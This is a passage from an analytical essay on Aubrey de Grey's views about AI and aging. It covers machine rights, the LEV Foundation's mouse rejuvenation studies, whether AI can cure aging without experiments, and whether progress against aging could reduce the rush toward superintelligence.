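Copying is a serious problem because if every copy of a program had a vote, whoever could pay for the most computers would win the election. More people now work on such questions than in 2015. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists AI agents and digital minds among its grand challenges, along with AI takeover. The copying problem is hard but not impossible to solve. A society could, for instance, give machines some protections while restricting how many copies anyone may make.

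The weaker part of the argument is its use of creativity as the dividing line. Many philosophers think a being's capacity to suffer matters most. Many countries restrict what researchers may do to mice, for example, even though mice don't invent anything. If suffering is the right test, we could have moral obligations to a minion but none to a highly creative machine, so building only minions would not avoid the question of what we owe machines.

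People can sometimes judge whether a creature is sentient even when it doesn't closely resemble them. In 2022 Britain legally recognised octopuses and crabs as sentient, after a review of the evidence that they feel pain. That kind of evidence is harder to trust with AI, because a system trained on human writing can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any. This gives some support to de Grey's pessimism.

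He believed that any possible technology that somebody wants will eventually exist, so he proposed an early test rather than a ban on thinking machines. He defined a machine as "aware" of its goal if it has an open-ended range of permitted ways to achieve it, since it can then check whether it has missed any. This definition covers only what a machine can do, not whether it feels anything. He wrote that people should think hard now about the rights of such machines and try out their conclusions on machines that are only slightly aware, well before recursive self-improvement arrives. He predicted that their best effort would fail utterly, and that the failure might persuade researchers to stop.

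By this definition the test is now due, because today's agents routinely look for methods that nobody gave them. But de Grey didn't say what would count as failure, and failure probably wouldn't stop anyone. People have argued for centuries about what they owe animals without giving up farming them. Companies that sell AI agents have just as much money at stake, and de Grey's view that technologies people want always get built suggests that these companies would carry on.

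### After the 2015 essay

De Grey's conjecture did not lead him to dismiss the Singularity. When a Reddit user asked him about the Singularity later in 2015, he said he expected the Methuselarity to come first, "but I could be wrong" (Future Timeline, *An interview with aging and longevity expert Aubrey de Grey*, 2015).

In interviews since then he has talked about AI mostly as a tool for biology. Live Forever Club's *Aubrey de Grey the big 2025 interview* (2025) summarises a LEVITY podcast interview in which he criticised the belief that AI alone will solve aging. The notes to a more recent podcast, Extrapolate's *How We End Aging in 15 Years*, describe a similar argument about the limits of AI in biology.

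He discussed the dangers with McCormack in about August 2026, in a segment of under three minutes titled "AlphaFold, AGI and AI Risk", starting at 1:12:32 (AlphaFold is DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins). The show notes don't include what he said about the risk, so it is unknown whether he still holds his 2015 views. His colleague David Wood, the LEV Foundation's executive director, has written about AI risk at length. In *Removing the pressure to rush*, Wood (2026) argued that progress against aging would make people less willing to gamble on superintelligence, but he was speaking for himself.

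It is also unclear whether de Grey has signed any open letter on AI. There is no confirmation that he signed, or was asked to sign, either of two letters organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns against the dangers of AI. One, in 2015, was about making AI robust and beneficial. The other, in October 2025, went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the technology is reliably safe and has public support. More than 700 people backed it, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025).

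## Whether aging or AI should come first

De Grey ranks aging as humanity's worst problem and unwanted work as its second worst. He has worked on both, and for several years he also advised an organisation that prioritised the dangers of AI over both. Donors with limited money have therefore wanted to know why they should spend it on aging.

### The case for aging

De Grey told McCormack that 110,000 people die of age-related causes every day. That comes to about 40 million people a year, or roughly two-thirds of all deaths.

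In *Rejuvenation Technology*, a talk from about 2019, de Grey made his case to effective altruists, who try to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. He put more weight on the suffering before death than on death itself, because aging kills people slowly, through years of physical and mental decline that also distress their families. He denied that aging was a problem only for rich countries. In the latest World Health Organization figures, no country had an average lifespan below 50, and none outside sub-Saharan Africa had one below 60.

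He also thought the early research was cheap. He said half a billion dollars over ten years would have been enough, and that by the time he spoke, perhaps half of that would do. Donors would have to pay for the hardest repairs, which investors avoid.

When the moderator asked whether a bioscientist would do more good in aging research or in pandemic prevention, de Grey said it depended on the particular laboratory and on whether pandemic prevention already had enough people, which he didn't know. So he can rank aging as the worst problem without claiming that everybody should work on it.

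He has been less careful in his claims about donations. In late 2025 he said on True Life Podcast's *Why We Will Defeat Aging in Our Lifetime* that every dollar given to the LEV Foundation "conservatively saves at least one life". He said its next mouse study would cost about $6 million. By his estimate, the study would have to save about six million lives, which would require bringing the defeat of aging forward by 55 days. That is a reasonable hope for a decisive experiment if damage repair works, but the estimate is not conservative, because it assumes that repair works.

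### Extinction

The interviewer from 80,000 Hours pointed out that de Grey advised the Singularity Institute and attracted the same sort of supporters, and asked whether those supporters should fund his organisation or the Institute. The interviewer quoted Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Institute, as arguing that AI might be one of the first technologies able to destroy humanity but that, unlike the others, it could prevent the remaining threats if done right.

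People who give priority to preventing extinction usually add that it would prevent all future lives as well as end present ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that a war killing everybody would be far worse than a war killing 99% of people, because the survivors of the second could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years. In 2003 Nick Bostrom, who also advised the Institute, calculated that if future lives count fully, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth delaying technological progress by more than ten million years, which would make a delay of a few decades in curing aging matter very little by comparison.

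De Grey rejected the premise, saying that the only difference he could see between losing everyone at once and losing 150,000 people a day was that the slower loss allows more people to exist in the long run, "but so what?" His position resembles what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and that people who are never born have lost nothing.

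But his comparison fails even if we give no weight to future people. The median age of the world's population is about 31, so if humanity went extinct tomorrow, a typical person would lose more than 40 years of life. If de Grey is right that LEV is near, many people would lose far more, because they would otherwise have stopped aging.

Forty million deaths a year is about 0.5% of the 8.2 billion people now living. If only the deaths of people now living count, and all count equally, curing aging ten years sooner would justify at most about five percentage points of extra extinction risk. Anyone who thinks rushing to build superintelligence would add more risk than this should oppose rushing, even without Parfit's argument.

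De Grey told 80,000 Hours that AI would solve all other technological problems, including aging, provided somebody did it right, but he was not recommending a rush. He expected a good deal of progress against aging before "proper AI" arrived, and thought that pursuing both "as aggressively as possible" would save the most lives. This is sensible advice for a society, but it doesn't help a donor decide where to give. When the interviewer asked him to compare a $25 donation with one to a malaria charity, he reasoned that people cured of aging would have no fixed life expectancy, so the value had to be infinite. By the same reasoning, preventing extinction would also have infinite value, so the donor still couldn't choose between the two causes.

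### Would an AGI need the experiments?

If AI could cure aging by itself, building it might be the best way to help the old. A machine that matched the best biologists could read every paper and work around the clock, and its owners could run thousands of copies. After curing aging, the machine could work on other problems. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who also wants to end aging, put a modest version of this idea to de Grey in an interview that Fight Aging! quoted in 2011. He asked whether an AGI about as intelligent as a great human scientist, but able to hold all the world's biological data in its working memory, could bring about the Methuselarity in five or ten years.

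De Grey thought this highly unlikely if the AGI only analysed what people already knew. He gave the example of somatic gene therapy, which changes genes in the cells of a living patient. Curing aging would require much better gene therapy than existed, and he expected that to take "a lot of trial and error". He was still all for building such a system because, he said, he might be wrong, and even a small speed-up would save many lives. By his figures, a speed-up of one month would save more than three million.

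The Fight Aging! blogger was more dismissive. He expected little more than incremental advances in expert systems over the following two decades, and thought strong AI would come too late for people then approaching middle age. AI has advanced far beyond that forecast. De Grey's expectation that aging research would get well ahead of AI also looks wrong so far. AI systems now prove major theorems, while no treatment has given middle-aged people decades of extra health.

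He still gives much the same answer about experiments. In February 2025 he discussed "why AI won't solve aging without proper experimental data" with Ottsjö (2025), in *The Big 2025 Interview*. He later told Extrapolate that even a simulation of a single cell can mislead researchers who have no new physical data. In about August 2026 he made the case for experiments again, this time to McCormack.

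*RMR2*, a funding request from his LEV Foundation, supports this view with the example of AlphaFold, which DeepMind trained on protein structures that researchers had spent five decades collecting. Nobody has a comparable collection of results from animals that received many repairs at once, so an AI has little to learn from. But the example also supports the opposing view. Biologists had a large collection of structures for years before anybody wrote a program that could predict new ones accurately, so in those years they lacked good methods.

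De Grey does see some value in analysing old results. *The rodent aging interventions database (RAID)* (Peto, Floyd and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored, gathers published studies of longer-lived rodents and suggests that comparing enough of them as a group might help to reveal the mechanisms of aging. His foundation has also helped to develop Aubrai, an AI agent trained on his research. According to LEV Foundation's *Progress at LEVF* (2025), Aubrai's first public post was called "RMR2 should be funded".

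Kurzweil and the immunologist Derya Unutmaz expect more from AI. Kurzweil told StarTalk that for each year people live, medicine already adds part of a year to their remaining life expectancy, and that exponential progress will eventually add a full year. This is an extrapolation, and it doesn't account for how faster computers would shorten slow experiments.

On FoundMyFitness' *Why AI Could Add Decades to Your Lifespan*, Unutmaz gave a more specific argument for his claim that people who survive the next 10 to 15 years could live an extra 50. Modern laboratories can make millions of measurements at once, so he thinks the hard part is becoming interpreting them and choosing the next experiment, which AI does well. As an example, the programme's notes describe how OpenAI and the company Retro Biosciences used an AI model to redesign two of the four proteins that return adult cells to a stem-cell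 state. More than 30% of the new versions of one protein were better than the natural one at switching on key markers of that state. Combinations of the redesigned proteins raised the markers more than fiftyfold.

Those results came from cells in a dish, and researchers had to make and test the proteins. The results are consistent with both de Grey's claim that experiments are necessary and Unutmaz's claim that AI can make each experiment more productive. The two men disagree mainly about how much time AI will save.

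AI will save less time if it speeds up thinking but not testing. Scientists would then have a longer queue of untested ideas, and the speed of experiments would limit progress. But AI could also help them choose which ideas to test first, so a longer queue wouldn't necessarily slow progress.

Another problem for aging research is that lifespan takes a long time to measure. Even if a treatment is perfectly chosen, showing that it makes middle-aged mice live longer takes a year or more, and the same test in people could take decades. AI could shorten the wait by finding, for example, a blood test that reliably predicts how long a treated animal will live. Researchers would still have to check the blood test against real lifespans before trusting it.

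### The mouse studies

The LEV Foundation's first study shows that an experiment can reveal something nobody knew. The programme aims to achieve robust mouse rejuvenation (RMR), which means adding at least 12 months to both the average and the maximum lifespan of mice that are already middle-aged. According to LEV Foundation's *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation*, the study used 1,000 mice in ten groups for each sex. Treatment began when the mice were about 19 months old, and the study ended when the last mouse died on 12 February 2025.

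The full combination added only about four months, and de Grey wrote in *The Mouse That Could Change Everything* that rapamycin alone might add three or four. The three repairs therefore added little to what one existing drug might achieve. More mice reached old age, but the oldest did not live much longer than usual. The foundation called the result a "qualified win".

The most informative result came from the females that received the three repairs without rapamycin. They survived as well as the best groups for about a year, then died off quickly until their survival matched the untreated mice's. The foundation concluded that the repairs had worked but the damage had built up again after a single round of treatment. This is plausible, though a delayed side effect could produce the same pattern. Among the males, repairs that had looked weak or even harmful alone seemed to help when combined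 with rapamycin.

An AI might have prevented some of the study's problems. The study gave mice a drug against senescent cells, which have stopped dividing and harm the tissue around them. The drug had no significant effect on lifespan when given by mouth and without the other treatments, probably because its targeting part came off in the gut. A good chemist or AI model could have predicted that. Predicting the females' sudden decline from earlier studies of single treatments would probably have been much harder for either.

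The foundation has also stored frozen tissue and blood that could help explain the difference between the sexes. It says it could analyse the most important samples for $50,000 to $100,000 but does not have the money. This example supports de Grey's argument, because an AI cannot analyse measurements that nobody has made.

Fight Aging!'s *Treatment of Aging Will Require Combined Therapies, But Haphazard Combination Doesn't Work* takes a favourable view of the study. It reports that a team led by Brian Kennedy, who is on the foundation's scientific advisory board, found that most combinations of treatments that alter metabolism are not useful, so even a modest additive benefit is encouraging. But the result hardly tests the theory of damage repair. Untreated damage still kills, so de Grey should expect a small gain from a few repairs whether or not a complete set would work.

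The second study, RMR2, would use 2,000 mice and eight treatments. LEV Foundation plans to repeat some of the repairs and give rapamycin to every treated group. Eight treatments can make 256 combinations, including no treatment, and the study has room for 20. It would test each treatment alone, the sets of seven, and all eight together. If mice live longer on seven treatments than on all eight, the missing one is probably interfering with the others. The foundation expects little extra information from the 238 sets of two to six. If it is wrong, an AI that could pick the promising sets would be very useful.

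Several of the eight treatments are not clearly repairs. One is the hormone oxytocin, and another blocks a protein that promotes inflammation. Doubling the mice's remaining lifespan would be an extraordinary result, but it would not show that removing damage works better than adjusting metabolism, the claim that distinguishes de Grey from other researchers.

A shortage of money is delaying the study. In December 2025 the foundation said a pilot was under way and the main phase would probably start around the middle of 2026, with significant results in 2028. In its funding request, from about June 2026, the foundation still described the study as "now entering its pilot phase". The request lists $630,000 in funding, roughly a tenth of the $6 million de Grey says the study needs. The first study took two years, so if the main phase starts in 2027, full results will not arrive before 2029. De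 Grey told Ottsjö in February 2025 that he was close to achieving RMR within three years, but he will probably miss that date.

### Slowing the rush to superintelligence

David Wood, the foundation's executive director, thinks supporters of aging research and people worried about AI should both want this study to go ahead. He argues that people who see no hope of curing aging in time are more willing to gamble on superintelligence, reasoning that it might kill them but aging certainly will. If results in mice showed that existing medicine and today's AI could defeat aging, these people would have less reason to hurry, and developers would have more time to make AI safe. Wood presents this as an addition to AI safety research and regulation, and accepts that profit, prestige and rivalry between countries also drive the AI race.

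The foundation repeats Wood's argument in its funding request. De Grey is the foundation's president, but that doesn't mean he personally endorses the argument.

Wood claims that hopelessness about aging makes people reckless about AI, and his evidence is that he has "often heard" them reason this way. *Alex P's Shortform* similarly paraphrases the AI researcher Katja Grace as saying that many people may oppose slowing AI because they expect AGI to solve longevity. These reports make it likely that some people think like this, but they don't show how many do or whether any of them run AI companies. The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) names OpenAI's Sam Altman among the funders of anti-aging research, but that doesn't show that his interest in aging affects how fast he builds AI. A survey could test Wood's idea by showing credible evidence of progress on aging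 to some AI developers but not others, then asking both groups how much risk they would accept.

Even if Wood is right about the motive, the news about aging would have to be very good. Take someone who cares only about living long enough to escape aging. She thinks that superintelligence has a 90% chance of saving her if it does not kill everybody. If *p* is the chance that it does, and *q* is her chance of escaping aging without a rush, she will favour rushing whenever

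0.9 × (1 − *p*) > *q*

With *q* at 10%, she would accept almost any risk below 89%. If a successful mouse study raised *q* to 50%, de Grey's own estimate of the chance of LEV within 12 to 15 years, she would still accept a risk of up to 44%. Her limit would not fall to 11% until *q* reached about 80%. Most people also care about their families and the years they already expect to have, so they would be more cautious from the start, but for the same reason the mouse results would change their minds less.

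RMR may also come too late to influence AI companies. Wood thinks it is more likely to come from a third study than from the second, by the end of 2030. If Geoffrey Irving is right that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, the companies may make their riskiest decisions before then. Wood's best reply is that even partial success would weaken the belief that only superintelligence can cure aging, and RMR2 could achieve partial success sooner if somebody funded it.
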